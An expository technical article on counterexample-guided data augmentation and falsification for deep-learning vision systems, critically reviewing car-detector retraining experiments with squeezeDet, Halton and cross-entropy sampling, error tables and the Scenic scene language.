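# Counterexamples and adversarial examples as tools for improving deep-learning vision systems

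## How a failure found by search becomes training data

A deep-learning vision system learns its behaviour mostly from examples. Engineers choose the structure of a neural network, and a training program adjusts the network's numerical weights (often millions of them) until its outputs match the labels on a set of images. They usually judge the result on a test set, which contains labelled images not used in training. A high score means that the network does well, on average, on images like those in the test set, but it may still fail on images that are rare in the set or absent from it. A deliberate search can often find such failures quickly. In *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (2018), Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues searched for failures in a car detector that scored above 98% on its test set, and found hundreds of road scenes that it got wrong.

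A counterexample is an input on which a system violates a stated requirement. An engineer can label it correctly, add it to the training set and retrain the network. The network may then improve on similar scenes, or it may only fit those particular images and get worse on others. Telling these outcomes apart takes some care.

### Training a vision network and scoring it

An image classifier takes a grid of pixel values and outputs a score for each category (cat, lorry, stop sign). The category with the highest score is its answer. The network's weights start out random. The training program runs a small batch of labelled images through the network and computes the loss, a number that is large when the correct category gets a low score. It then computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which a slight change to each weight would raise the loss, and moves each weight a little the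 other way. After thousands of batches, the average loss over the training set is low. Because the procedure aims only to lower this average, it doesn't guarantee that the network will classify any particular image correctly, including a counterexample.

An object detector locates objects as well as naming them, so it outputs boxes, each with a category and a confidence score. Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well a predicted box fits the true one. It is the area that both boxes cover divided by the area that at least one of them covers. Suppose a car fills a box 100 pixels wide and 60 high, and the detector draws a box of the same size 20 pixels too far to the right. The two boxes share 80 × 60 = 4,800 pixels and together cover 7,200, so the IoU is 0.67. With an error of 40 pixels, the IoU drops to 3,600/8,400, or 0.43. Dreossi and colleagues accept a box as a detection when the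 IoU exceeds 0.5, so only the box with the 20-pixel error counts.

Suppose a picture shows three cars and the detector draws four boxes. Two boxes fit their cars, one is 40 pixels off the third car, and one surrounds a bush. That makes two true positives, two false positives (boxes that match no car) and one false negative (a car that no box matches). Precision is the share of drawn boxes that are right, here 2/4 = 0.50. Recall is the share of real cars that the detector found, here 2/3 = 0.67. The misplaced box lowers both precision and recall, because it counts as a false positive and leaves the third car unmatched.

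Dreossi and colleagues call a picture misclassified if precision or recall on it falls below 0.75. Their pictures hold at most three cars, so missing even one lowers recall to 2/3 or less, and the picture counts as misclassified. One spurious box has the same result if the detector correctly finds two cars, because precision is then 2/3, but not if it correctly finds three, because precision is then exactly 0.75.

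### Looking for a failure and proving that there is none

What counts as a counterexample therefore depends on the specification, a precise statement of what the system must do, against which one can check an output. Specifications are harder to write for vision than for a sorting program, because nobody can define a car in terms of pixels. If a renderer made the picture, engineers can instead check the output against the renderer's settings, which record where the car is. If the picture is a photograph with a known label, they can require that the network's answer stay the same under any sufficiently small change to the pixels. A slightly altered image that breaks this requirement is an adversarial example. Engineers can also write the specification for the whole machine rather than for the network's output. Ghosh (2019), in *Oracle-Guided Design and Analysis of Learning-Based Cyber-Physical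 Systems*, recommends this because requirements for a single learned component are often hard to express mathematically.

People confuse falsification, which is the search for a counterexample to a specification, with verification, which is a proof that no counterexample exists in a stated set of inputs.

Suppose a renderer has one setting, brightness *b*, which runs from 0 to 1, and the detector's margin on the rendered car (its score minus the score it needs) is |*b* − 0.65| − 0.02. The specification is that the margin stays positive at every brightness. A tester tries the eleven values 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1 and gets a positive margin each time, the smallest being 0.03. Yet the detector misses the car everywhere between 0.63 and 0.67. A hundred random values would have about a 98% chance of including one in that range, and a search that starts at 0.6 and follows the margin's slope downward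 would reach it in a few steps.

Now suppose that retraining changes the margin to |*b* − 0.65| + 0.01. The same eleven tests come out positive again, but now we can also prove that the margin is at least 0.01 at all of the infinitely many settings, because an absolute value is never negative. The eleven tests found no failure in either the faulty detector or the sound one, so passing them does not show that a detector is sound. Ghosh makes the same point about random simulation, which permits no conclusion when the samples contain no failure.

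α,β-CROWN, a current verifier, proves properties of real networks by computing bounds. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order of work. The program first uses gradient search from many starting points to look for a counterexample. If it finds none, it encloses each nonlinear function in the network between straight lines and uses these to calculate a lower bound on the margin across the whole input range. A positive bound proves that the margin stays positive there. If the bound is negative, the lines may have been too loose, so the program splits the range into pieces, where straight lines fit more closely, and tries again. It ends with "verified", "falsified" or, if time runs out, "unknown".

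Verification is clearly preferable to falsification, but it requires someone to describe the system, its environment and the requirement mathematically. Falsification needs only a working simulator and a test for whether a run went wrong.

### The loop from program synthesis

The idea of feeding counterexamples back to whatever produced the faulty design predates its use in vision. In 2006 Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, in *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs*, described a system for writing fast low-level code. The programmer supplies a slow, obvious program as the specification and a fast program with holes in it, called a sketch. One example isolates the rightmost 0 in a string of bits, so that 1010 0111 gives 0000 1000. The specification loops over the bits, and the sketch is the single expression ~(x + ??) & (x + ??), where ~ flips every bit, & keeps the bits that are 1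 on both sides, and each ?? is a hole for a constant. The system finds the right constants, 0 and 1, as follows.

1. It picks a random input and puts it on a list.
2. A solver looks for constants that make the sketch agree with the specification on every input on the list. If no such constants exist, the sketch itself is wrong and the loop stops.
3. Another solver takes the completed program and looks for any input at all on which it differs from the specification. If this solver proves that there is none, the program is finished.
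4. Otherwise the input on which they differ is a counterexample. It goes on the list, and the loop returns to step 2.

The loop has to end, because there are finitely many inputs and every counterexample is a new one. In the worst case it would go through all of them, but it rarely comes close. Solar-Lezama and colleagues needed 24 passes for a program that computes the parity of a 32-bit word, which has about 4.3 billion possible inputs. They noticed that the number of passes grew with the number of unknown bits in the holes and depended little on the number of possible inputs. Their hardest case was one round of the AES cipher, with 32,768 unknown bits in a lookup table. It took 655 passes, because each counterexample settled only a few entries of the table. Finding constants took 13 minutes and checking them took 66 minutes.

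This is usually called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, or CEGIS. In *Sketching Concurrent Data Structures*, Solar-Lezama, Jones and Bodík use the name for a later version that handles concurrent programs. "Inductive" refers to step 2, which generalises from examples.

In a simple example, each picture has a brightness level from 0 to 99, and the specification is that levels of 37 and above are "day" and the rest are "night". The learner, which proposes rules, starts with only the form of the rule, "day if the level is at least *t*", where *t* is a whole number from 0 to 100. It always proposes the middle of the thresholds still possible, rounded down. The checker returns any level on which the proposed rule is wrong, with the correct label.

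| Proposed *t* | Counterexample | Correct label | Thresholds still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | day | 0 to 45 |
| 22 | 30 | night | 31 to 45 |
| 38 | 37 | day | 31 to 37 |
| 34 | 35 | night | 36 and 37 |
| 36 | 36 | night | 37 |
| 37 | none | | 37 |

Five counterexamples are enough to find the correct rule, and two of them, 36 (night) and 37 (day), are enough to determine it by the end. Someone who drew labelled levels at random would need 150 draws on average to get both. The method needs fewer examples because it takes them from where the current rule is wrong, so they cluster near the boundary. However, to find them the checker had to compare the rule with the specification on up to 100 levels in each round, and on all 100 in the last round.

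The result also depends on how good the checker is. A checker that tried only odd levels would find no fault with a threshold of 36, so the loop would stop there, one level short. In *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, Jha and Seshia (2015) distinguish two queries that a learner can make. A correctness query always returns a counterexample if the candidate is wrong, while a counterexample query returns one only if the checker manages to find it. They model CEGIS with the counterexample query, so a loop can count as CEGIS even if it cannot certify its own output.

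### What carries over to vision

Dreossi and colleagues describe their scheme as an instance of CEGIS in which the network is the program under construction, and Ghosh describes the parts. The candidate is a network with its current weights, drawn from all networks with the same structure. The learner is the training procedure. The checker may render scenes and compare the detector's boxes with the known positions of the cars. It may also be an attack, which follows the gradient with respect to the pixels while keeping the weights fixed, or a verifier such as α,β-CROWN. The engineers add whatever the checker returns to the training set with its correct label, then train again.

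The analogy is loose at step 2. The solver there must satisfy every example on the list or report that it cannot, whereas training only lowers the average loss. A counterexample added to 10,000 images has about a ten-thousandth of the weight in that average, so training may well leave the error in place if correcting it would raise the loss on other images. Training may also correct the error but introduce new ones on images the model used to handle correctly. Unlike in the brightness problem, where each counterexample permanently ruled out some thresholds, a counterexample in vision rules out nothing permanently. Jha and Seshia distinguish exact learning, which must meet a formal specification, from approximate learning, which tolerates some misclassification and optimises a loss function. The argument that the loop must end does not apply to approximate learning.

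A checker that finds an input on which the candidate fails does not always supply the correct label, and Jha and Seshia note that a separate query may be necessary to get it. A renderer supplies the label along with the image. When an attack modifies a photograph, the new image keeps the original's label, which is safe only if the change has not altered what the picture shows.

There is some evidence that training on individual failures is not the best use of a verifier. Li and colleagues, who work on controllers rather than vision, find that CEGIS training typically needs specially designed starting weights and can leave a network that is hard to verify. They favour training directly on the verifier's guaranteed bounds over whole regions of input. For a simulated quadrotor, this produced a model that was five times faster to verify than one trained by CEGIS.

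Counterexample-guided training adds only inputs on which the current network demonstrably fails, and usually generates them for the purpose. This distinguishes it from three similar methods. Ordinary data augmentation adds cropped, flipped or blurred copies of the training images, regardless of what the network already gets right. Hard-example mining searches existing images and trains more on those the network handles worst. Active learning picks unlabelled images, often those the network is least certain about, and asks a person to label them, but the network need not be wrong about any of them.

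The significance of a reported accuracy gain from counterexamples depends on the test images. A gain is most likely on new failures from the same search, since the added training images came from that search. Ordinary test images are a harder test and, for a network trained on rendered scenes, real photographs are harder still. In some applications, a gain on new failures may justify a loss on ordinary images, but that is a different result from a gain on both.

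The gain from retraining also needs a baseline. A network retrained on 1,000 counterexamples has had 1,000 extra images and some extra training, and 1,000 randomly chosen images would probably have helped somewhat too. Even a comparison with random images can overstate the benefit of the search, because it leaves out the work of finding the counterexamples. In the brightness problem, the checker made up to 600 comparisons to produce five examples, and rendering or attacking images takes far more computation than comparing two numbers. A fair test compares the search with the best other use of the same rendering, computing and labelling.

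## A car detector retrained on rendered scenes it got wrong

Dreossi and colleagues tested squeezeDet, a neural network that finds cars quickly enough for use in a self-driving vehicle. They trained it on 1,500 pictures and tested it on another 750, all from their own program. On the test set, precision averaged 0.985 per picture and recall 0.984. The same program supplied the counterexamples for retraining.

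The program makes each picture by pasting one, two or three cars onto a road background. It has 35 backgrounds and 36 car models. Fourteen numbers describe each picture: the background, the model of each car, each car's sideways position and distance, and the brightness, sharpness, contrast and colour of the whole image. For each background, a person draws a trapezoid on the road to mark where cars may go, and sets how large a car should look at the near and far edges. The program works out the sizes in between. Because it places the cars itself, it can label every picture automatically.

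Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2017) used a simpler version of the program in *Systematic Testing of Convolutional Neural Networks for Autonomous Driving* to map detectors' failures without retraining them. They pasted a Honda Civic onto a country road in 1,000 ways. SqueezeDet had a blind spot for cars partway down the road on the right, while Yolo, a general-purpose detector, had one on the far left. The 2018 experiment varied all fourteen settings and kept each picture on which precision or recall fell below 0.75.

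### Four ways of choosing scenes

The simplest way to search is uniform random sampling, which gives every value of a setting the same chance of being chosen. But random points tend to clump, leaving gaps where a failure could go unnoticed.

A Halton sequence fills the space more evenly. Values for the first setting come from counting upwards in binary, reversing the digits and putting them after the point. For example, 6 is 110 in binary, which becomes 0.011, or 3/8. The sequence starts 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8, so each new value falls in a gap left by earlier ones. The second setting uses base 3 (1/3, 2/3, 1/9, 4/9), the third uses base 5, and so on through the prime numbers. If the first setting is brightness and the second is a car's sideways position, the first three scenes are (0.50, 0.33), (0.25, 0.67) and (0.75, 0.11).

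The usual measure of evenness is discrepancy, which is based on the difference between the share of the points that fall in a box and the share of the space that the box fills. If 31 of 100 points fall in a box that fills a quarter of the space, the difference is 0.06. The star discrepancy is the largest such difference over all boxes inside the space, and Halton sequences keep it low.

Cross-entropy sampling, unlike the other methods, uses its earlier results to choose new scenes. It draws a batch of scenes from a probability distribution, picks out those on which the detector did worst, and shifts the distribution towards them. After a few rounds, most draws come from regions where the detector has already failed. The failures it finds are more severe than those from uniform sampling (the original squeezeDet has an average precision of 0.37 on them, against 0.62), and they tend to resemble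 one another. In *VERIFAI*, a toolkit that includes these methods, Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019) recommend ignoring earlier results when building a varied set, and using them to find more failures of the same kind quickly.

The fourth method is uniform sampling with a rule that any two counterexamples must be at least 0.5 apart. The distance between two scenes is 1 if the backgrounds differ, plus 1 for each different car model, plus the straight-line distance between the ten remaining settings. Any change of background or car puts two scenes at least 1 apart, so the rule excludes only near-repeats with the same cars and the same background. With three cars there are about 1.6 million combinations of cars and background, so the rule should seldom exclude anything.

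In 10,000 tries, uniform sampling found 103 errors, the distance-constrained version 96, and Halton sampling 287. Halton's better coverage alone can't explain its lead, because evenly spread points should land in the failing part of the space in proportion to its size, and random points do the same on average. Even coverage mainly helps a search find its first failures sooner. That fits the results in *Paracosm* (2019), which describes a tool for testing self-driving systems in simulation. In its tests at a pedestrian crossing, Halton sampling revealed more failures than random sampling, especially when there were few tests.

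Most of this advantage should disappear over 10,000 tries. Part of the explanation may be a known weakness of Halton sequences in many dimensions. A standard sequence for fourteen settings uses the primes 41 and 43 for the last two, and its first 40 points lie on a straight line in those two settings, so some combinations come up too often. The reported search times are also puzzling. Finding a counterexample took 30 seconds on average with uniform sampling and 92 seconds with Halton, although Halton needed only about a third as many tries.

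### How much retraining helped

For each of the four methods, Dreossi and colleagues collected 1,500 counterexamples. They added half to the original training set and kept the other half as a test set. A fifth test set mixed all four kinds. For comparison, they trained a detector with standard augmentation, randomly cropping, flipping and blurring half of the original training pictures. They trained every detector for 65 passes through its data and averaged the results over five experiments. The table gives the average gain over the original detector across the five test sets.

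| Change to the training set | Precision gain (points) | Recall gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard augmentation | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Uniform counterexamples | 14.4 | 14.6 |
| Halton counterexamples | 16.0 | 13.3 |
| Cross-entropy counterexamples | 16.1 | 6.2 |
| Distance-constrained counterexamples | 14.9 | 14.3 |

These averages are calculated from the paper's individual scores. They match the averages in its text except for Halton's recall gain, which is 14.57 in the text but 13.3 when calculated from the scores. The uniform detector's recall gain rounds to 14.57, so this looks like a copying error. Dreossi and colleagues judge Halton sampling best for precision and recall together, and attribute this to the variety of its pictures. With the corrected figure, the three methods are effectively tied, with the two gains averaging 14.7 points for Halton, 14.6 for the distance-constrained method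 and 14.5 for uniform sampling.

The detector trained on counterexamples from cross-entropy sampling gained as much precision as any other but less than half as much recall, so it drew fewer wrong boxes but still missed many cars. Even on new cross-entropy failures, its recall was 0.70, compared with 0.72 for the detector trained on uniform counterexamples. SqueezeDet seems to have learned less about finding cars from a narrow set of severe failures than from a varied set of milder ones.

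### Scores on pictures chosen because a detector failed

These test sets contain only pictures that the original detector got wrong under the 0.75 rule. It still has an average precision of 0.62 on the uniform set because it got some of the boxes in those pictures right. No other detector has this disadvantage. Even a second squeezeDet, trained on the same data from different random starting weights, would make somewhat different mistakes and so would probably score higher without being any better.

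Results from image classification suggest how large this effect can be. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) trained the same network structure twice on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The two networks had nearly the same error rate on the test images, 30.24% for the first and 30.29% for the second. On 6.44% of the test images, the first network was right and the second was wrong. Given the two error rates, the second must have been right on about 6.39% of the test images that the first got wrong, which is 21% of the first network's errors. On a test set made only of those errors, the first network would score 0% and the second 21%.

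Some of the gains in the table must come from this effect, including perhaps much of the 4.9 points for standard augmentation. The gap between standard augmentation and the counterexample methods, 9.5 to 11.2 points of precision, is more trustworthy because the search didn't target any of the retrained detectors, so none of them has the original's disadvantage.

How much the effect matters also depends on how strictly the pictures are chosen. For *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected photographs that two ResNet-50 classifiers got wrong. They discarded a photograph if either network classified any of ten crops correctly or gave the right category more than 15% confidence. They then picked clear pictures by hand, keeping 80 of 81,413 dragonfly photographs. A different network, DenseNet-121, classified only about 2% of the finished set correctly, so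 the failures were not quirks of one training run. Dreossi and colleagues instead apply a single threshold once, which also lets in near misses, such as a box with an IoU of 0.49.

Selected test sets are also a poor basis for ranking models. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) used various language models to filter out easier test questions. Stronger filtering models lowered every model's score and changed their ranking. On two of the datasets, all the models ended up between about 35% and 45%, where a few answers either way can change a model's rank. The differences of one or two points between uniform, Halton and distance-constrained training may likewise be too small to rank those methods reliably.

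The selected sets also represent a small part of what the program can produce. Uniform search found 103 errors in 10,000 tries, so its counterexamples represent about 1% of scenes. The ordinary test set suggests a somewhat higher share, at least 1.6%, because average recall was 0.984 and one missed car is enough to count a picture as an error. A 14-point gain on 1% of scenes raises the overall average by only about 0.14 points. This is why precision on the original test set rose so little, from 0.985 to at most 0.997, even after three rounds of retraining.

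That small rise can still be worth having. It recovers about three quarters of the precision that squeezeDet had been losing, and rare scenes matter a great deal for a car that encounters thousands of scenes a day. But the rise took over a thousand extra training pictures and is much smaller than a 14-point gain.

### The missing comparison with ordinary new scenes

The comparison with standard augmentation doesn't show that the detectors improved because the added scenes were ones the original detector got wrong. The counterexamples were 750 new scenes, with new combinations of cars, positions and lighting, while standard augmentation added only altered versions of existing scenes. Dreossi and colleagues did not include a control that added 750 new, randomly chosen pictures from the same program.

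Such a control would contain only about eight failures at the 1% rate, so it might well have done worse on the counterexample sets. A tougher control would train on every picture the search generates. At 103 errors per 10,000 tries, the search has to make about 73,000 pictures to find 750 counterexamples. All of them are labeled automatically, but the experiment discards 99%. Training on all 73,000 would take more computing time, but it would show whether selecting the counterexamples improved the detector or only saved computation.

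*Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* (2019) includes something close to the simpler control, with a different detector. The study trained the detector on 900 driving photographs, then pasted extra objects into those photographs and recorded which of the new pictures caused errors. It continued training in three ways and scored the results by mean average precision (mAP), which combines precision and recall into a score from 0 to 100. The detector averaged 9.3 with the original photographs alone, 10.5 with 900 pasted pictures that had caused errors, and 8.6 with 900 that nobody had checked for errors.

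This result favours training on the failures, and the test photographs weren't selected for difficulty. But there were only 100 test photographs, and all three scores are very low. The labels are also doubtful, because each pasted picture kept the label of its original photograph, which apparently left the added object unlabelled. Training may therefore have penalised the detector for finding that object, which could be why the unchecked pictures did harm.

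More recent evidence is less encouraging. *Concentration, Not Uncertainty* (2026), a paper on detecting camouflaged objects, generated new images resembling the real ones on which its model was least confident, and compared their effect with that of 1,000 generated images drawn uniformly at random. It reports that targeting did not help. This isn't a direct test of counterexamples, because low confidence is not the same as a known error, but it does use the right baseline. *Synthetic Augmentation for Data-Scarce Object Detection* (2026) found no uniform benefit from generated images across six datasets, and filtering the images did not reliably help. In a later case, a system for steering a taxiing aircraft, counterexamples did no better than more ordinary training data.

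The training half and the test half of each counterexample set draw on the same 36 car models and 35 backgrounds. When squeezeDet was retrained on 750 of its failures, it could have improved by learning to recognize those particular images. That improvement would carry over to the test half but not to an unfamiliar car. Holding back a few cars and backgrounds from training would have tested for this.

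Dreossi and colleagues used only synthetic pictures, so that the training, test and counterexample sets would all come from one source, and they leave real photographs to future work. This makes the comparison cleaner but leaves open whether the method helps on a road. *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations* (2024) gives some reason for caution. When a network was retrained on simulated failures and scored on real street photographs, raw simulator images gave worse results than images that a second network had first made more realistic.

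### Repeating the loop

Dreossi and colleagues also ran the whole procedure several times, using uniform sampling. In each cycle they searched for failures of the current best detector and kept half of them as a test set. They then trained four new detectors, adding enough of the remaining counterexamples to equal 8%, 17%, 35% or 50% of the original training set. The best of the four became the target of the next search. Earlier counterexamples stayed in the training set.

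The first search took about 6 hours, the second 14 and the third 26. The researchers stopped the fourth after more than 50 hours. They describe the growing difficulty as an informal measure of increasing assurance, not a proof. The best detector from each cycle had the following precision:

| Detector | Original test set | Failures of the original | Failures of cycle 1's best | Failures of cycle 2's best |
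|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.985 | 0.696 | | |
| Best of cycle 1 | 0.988 | 0.820 | 0.592 | |
| Best of cycle 2 | 0.990 | 0.865 | 0.822 | 0.531 |
| Best of cycle 3 | 0.997 | 0.838 | 0.810 | 0.879 |

A detector's score on its own counterexamples is a poor measure of how good it is, because those images were selected because it got them wrong. The best detector of cycle 2 beats its predecessors on every set they share, but it scores only 0.531 on its own counterexamples, lower than either predecessor scored on its own.

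The last row is more worrying, because the best detector of cycle 3 does well on the newest failures but slightly worse than its predecessor on both older sets. These drops of 2.7 and 1.2 points would mean little by themselves, since results varied a lot with the number of added pictures. In cycle 3, for example, precision on the newest failures was 0.758, 0.879, 0.770 and 0.790 as the number rose.

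Seven of the eight detectors trained in cycles 2 and 3 had lower precision on the first set of failures than the detector whose training set they inherited. In cycle 2, three of the four scored between 0.729 and 0.773, compared with 0.820 for the previous detector, even though they were trained on all of its pictures and more. Luck may explain part of the decline in cycle 3, because the previous detector was the best of four and may have scored unusually well by chance. Luck is a less likely explanation for cycle 2, where the previous detector had scored about the same as two of its three rivals.

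Dreossi and colleagues emphasise that accuracy on the original test set improves over time. This is true of the best detector in each cycle, but one detector from cycle 3 has a precision of 0.983, slightly below the original detector's. The original test set contains too few hard scenes to show when retraining has undone earlier fixes, so anyone running such a loop has to keep the old counterexample sets and test on them every time.

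Keeping the old pictures in the training set apparently isn't enough to preserve the fixes. Yan and colleagues studied the same problem in classifiers. They call an image a negative flip if the old network classified it correctly and the new one doesn't. They first tried giving extra weight to the images that the old network classified correctly. On ImageNet this reduced negative flips only from 6.44% to 5.72%, and on iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs, it increased them from 7.77% to 11.07%.

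A method they call focal distillation worked much better. It adds a penalty to the loss for each training image:

(α + β·*c*) × ½‖new scores − old scores‖²

Here *c* is 1 if the old network classified the image correctly and 0 otherwise, while α and β set the strength of the penalty. The penalty grows as the new network's scores depart from the old one's, and it is larger for images the old network classified correctly. On ImageNet, negative flips fell to 2.35%, while the overall error rate rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%. Nobody has shown that this would work for squeezeDet's counterexamples, but the ImageNet result shows that training can reduce the loss of earlier fixes.

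Newer systems use the same loop with far more capable image generators. *DriveDreamer-RSI* (2026) generates scenes that target a driving perception model's current weaknesses, and changes the targets as the model learns. Such a system could target an old weakness that reappeared, but only if it kept testing for it.

### Error tables

The detector gets most randomly generated pictures right, so Dreossi and colleagues look for patterns in its failures to guide the search for more. They record each counterexample as a row in an error table. The columns hold the settings that produced the picture, along with descriptive features such as the colour of the cars or the direction they face. For features without a natural order, such as car model, they count which values or combinations occur most often. In one set of 500 counterexamples, a forest road with one white car facing away and the other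 cars facing the camera appeared 13 times. From this they infer that the detector misses white cars driving away on forest roads.

Thirteen cases in 500 is weak evidence for that. Telling whether a combination is hard for the detector or merely common also requires knowing how often it appeared in the pictures the detector handled correctly.

For features with a natural order, such as brightness and position, Dreossi and colleagues use principal component analysis. This finds the direction along which the counterexamples vary most and gives each feature a value for how much it contributes to that direction. They interpret these values in two contradictory ways. They first explain that the detector is sensitive to features with small values, while a large value marks a "don't care", a feature that can change without affecting the failure. They then report large values for the first car's sideways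 position (0.74), brightness (0.45) and contrast (0.44), and conclude that the detector is not robust to changes in these features. Later, with values of 0.77 for position and 0.28 to 0.44 for sharpness, contrast and brightness, they return to the first interpretation and conclude that image quality matters more than position.

The first reading is right in a simple case. Suppose brightness and position both run from 0 to 1, and a detector fails whenever brightness is above 0.9, wherever the car is. The failures then cover the full range of positions but only a thin band of brightness, so their main direction of spread lies almost entirely along position. Position gets a value near 1 and brightness a value near 0, although brightness causes every failure. With real data, comparing the failures with the successes would be safer than relying on either reading.

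The guided search still worked. The most common cars among the failures were a white Porsche, a yellow Corvette and a light green Fiat, and the most common backgrounds were a narrow forest bridge, an indoor car park and a city centre. When Dreossi and colleagues limited the search to the parts of the space that their analysis had identified, they found 329 errors in 10,000 tries, about three times as many as with uniform sampling and slightly more than the 287 from Halton sampling. The counts of cars and backgrounds don't depend on the disputed interpretation, and may account for much of the improvement.

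They then retrained squeezeDet with 250 of the guided counterexamples. Its precision averaged 0.778 on the four test sets for which they give results, against 0.783 for the detector trained on 750 uniform counterexamples. They present this as similar accuracy from a third of the pictures, but the repeated loop suggests that the error table may not be the reason. There, 255 uniform counterexamples gave a precision of 0.820 on new failures, while 750 gave 0.800. The first few hundred counterexamples may provide most of the improvement, however one finds them. Training a detector on 250 uniform counterexamples and scoring it on the same four test sets would have settled this. The results also leave out the cross-entropy test set, which was the hardest.

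Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019) later made the approach more systematic in *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging*. They tested squeezeDet on scenes from the video game Grand Theft Auto V and recorded its successes and failures. They then used decision trees and a related method to find rules that separate the two. One rule described a car of certain models, less than 8.84 metres away, in one part of the map. In the scenario this rule came from, squeezeDet had failed on 34.7% of the generated scenes. When they generated only scenes that satisfied the rule, it failed on 87.2%.

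## Turning one failure into a class of hard scenes with Scenic

Kim and colleagues' rule about cars less than 8.84 metres away describes a class of scenes. Scenic is a programming language for writing such descriptions and generating new scenes from them. Fremont, Yue and colleagues introduced the language in *Scenic* (2019) and tried it on squeezeDet, again with pictures from Grand Theft Auto V.

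### A program for one car behind another

A Scenic program defines a probability distribution over scenes, and each run draws one scene from it. This program, slightly simplified from the original, places one car partly behind another:

```
ego = Car
front = Car visible
side = Uniform(-1, 1) * (1.25, 2.75)
Car beyond front by side @ (4, 10)
```

The first line creates `ego`, the car that carries the camera. It gives no position, so Scenic uses the default for cars, which is a random point on the road, facing the direction of traffic. The second line puts another car, `front`, somewhere in the camera's view. The third picks a distance between 1.25 and 2.75 metres, to the left or right with equal chance. The last line adds a car that far to the side of `front` and 4 to 10 metres beyond it, as seen from the camera. Scenic uses defaults for everything else. For example, a car's model is one of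 13, and its colour follows the statistics for real cars.

The full program also turns each car by up to 10° from the direction of the road. A variable in Scenic holds a single drawn value, so the program has to draw a new angle for each car. Otherwise all three would turn by the same amount.

Random placement would sometimes put two cars in the same spot. Scenic excludes such scenes with hard requirements, which every scene must satisfy. By default, objects must lie inside the permitted area, must not intersect, and must be visible from `ego`. The programmer can also require, for instance, that an oncoming car roughly face the camera.

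Scenic enforces these requirements by rejection sampling. It draws a complete scene, checks it, and starts again if any requirement fails. The scenes that pass keep their relative probabilities, so the method samples from exactly the right distribution. It can be slow, though: if one scene in 200 passes, Scenic needs 200 draws on average to produce one. Fremont and colleagues needed several hundred at most, which took a few seconds. Scenic also reduces the number of draws by excluding positions that can't meet the requirements, such as those where part of the car would extend past the edge of the road.

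A soft requirement has to hold only some of the time. Scenic enforces `require[0.5]` with probability 0.5 and otherwise ignores it. If the condition holds in 20% of unrestricted scenes, it will hold in all of the enforced half and a fifth of the other half, or 60% overall. This works only if Scenic keeps the same random choice until it accepts a scene. The paper's formal definition makes a new choice after each rejected scene. Enforced attempts are rejected more often, so under that definition the condition would hold in only a third of the results, less than the required half.

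A program may produce a slightly different class of scenes from the one its author intended. The occlusion program doesn't require the cars to overlap in the picture, so if the front car is 40 metres away, a car 2.75 metres to one side may be in full view. Fremont and colleagues also had to estimate the game's road map from a bird's-eye image, and they removed by hand the pictures that showed cars on pavements or central reservations.

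### Replacing 5% of the training pictures

Fremont and colleagues chose occlusion as an obvious hard case, without first searching for failures. They trained squeezeDet on 5,000 pictures from Driving in the Matrix, a set of screenshots taken while the game's own software drove around. They then replaced 250 of the pictures with ones from the occlusion program and trained again. The table gives averages and spreads over eight training runs, each with a different random selection of pictures.

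| Test pictures | Measure | Original set | 5% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Precision | 72.9 ± 3.7 | 73.1 ± 2.3 |
| Ordinary | Recall | 37.1 ± 2.1 | 37.0 ± 1.6 |
| Overlapping cars | Precision | 62.8 ± 6.1 | 68.9 ± 3.2 |
| Overlapping cars | Recall | 65.7 ± 4.0 | 67.3 ± 2.4 |

If the spreads are standard deviations, the 95% confidence interval for the 6.1-point rise in precision runs from just under 1 point to about 11.5. So the rise is probably real, but its size is very uncertain, and the small rise in recall could easily be chance. The evidence is firmer for average precision, a score that combines precision and recall, which rose from 61.7 ± 2.2 to 65.8 ± 1.2 on overlapping cars. On ordinary pictures it went from 36.1 to 36.0 with spreads of about 1, which makes a loss of much more than 1 point unlikely. These calculations cover only the variation between training runs. Each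 test set has only 200 pictures, and a different 200 would give somewhat different scores.

The design avoids two problems in Dreossi and colleagues' experiment, because the test pictures weren't selected from the original detector's failures and the training set stayed the same size. But the new training pictures differ from the old ones in more than occlusion. They come from the same program as the overlapping test pictures and always show exactly two cars, so squeezeDet may have benefited simply from training on pictures of that kind.

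To address this, Fremont and colleagues ran a second experiment. They started with 1,000 pictures from a Scenic program that places two cars anywhere in view, and replaced 10%, 20% or 30% of them with pictures of overlapping cars. Recall on overlapping cars rose from 82.1 to 86.9, 89.7 and 90.1, with spreads below 2 points. Scores on ordinary two-car pictures stayed about the same. Because both kinds of picture now came from similar programs, this is better evidence that the added occlusion caused the improvement.

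Both experiments showed the same trade-off, but the first mainly reduced wrong boxes, while the second mainly reduced missed cars. The paper nevertheless describes them as having the same result.

### One car detected as three

For the debugging experiment, Fremont and colleagues trained another squeezeDet on 4,000 Scenic pictures, 1,000 each with one, two, three and four cars. They first tested it under fixed conditions. Precision was 85.7% on sunny noons and 72.8% on rainy midnights, while recall hardly changed (94.3% and 92.8%). Rain and darkness together mostly added wrong boxes rather than missed cars, but this test can't separate their effects.

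They then picked one failure, an image of a single car seen from behind at a slight angle. SqueezeDet drew three boxes, one of them correct, so precision was 33.3% and recall was 100%. They rewrote the scene as a Scenic program, made nine versions that each let different properties vary, and generated 150 images from each version. Recall was at least 98.6% throughout. If precision stays low when a property varies, the failure doesn't depend much on that property.

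| What could vary | Precision |
|---|---|
| Car model and colour | 80.3 |
| Background | 50.5 |
| Slight changes in position, direction and colour | 62.8 |
| Position, but always close | 53.1 |
| Position, at the same viewing angle | 58.9 |
| Position and viewing angle | 67.5 |
| Background, model and colour | 61.3 |
| Position, but always close and at the same viewing angle | 52.4 |
| Position and model, but always close | 58.6 |

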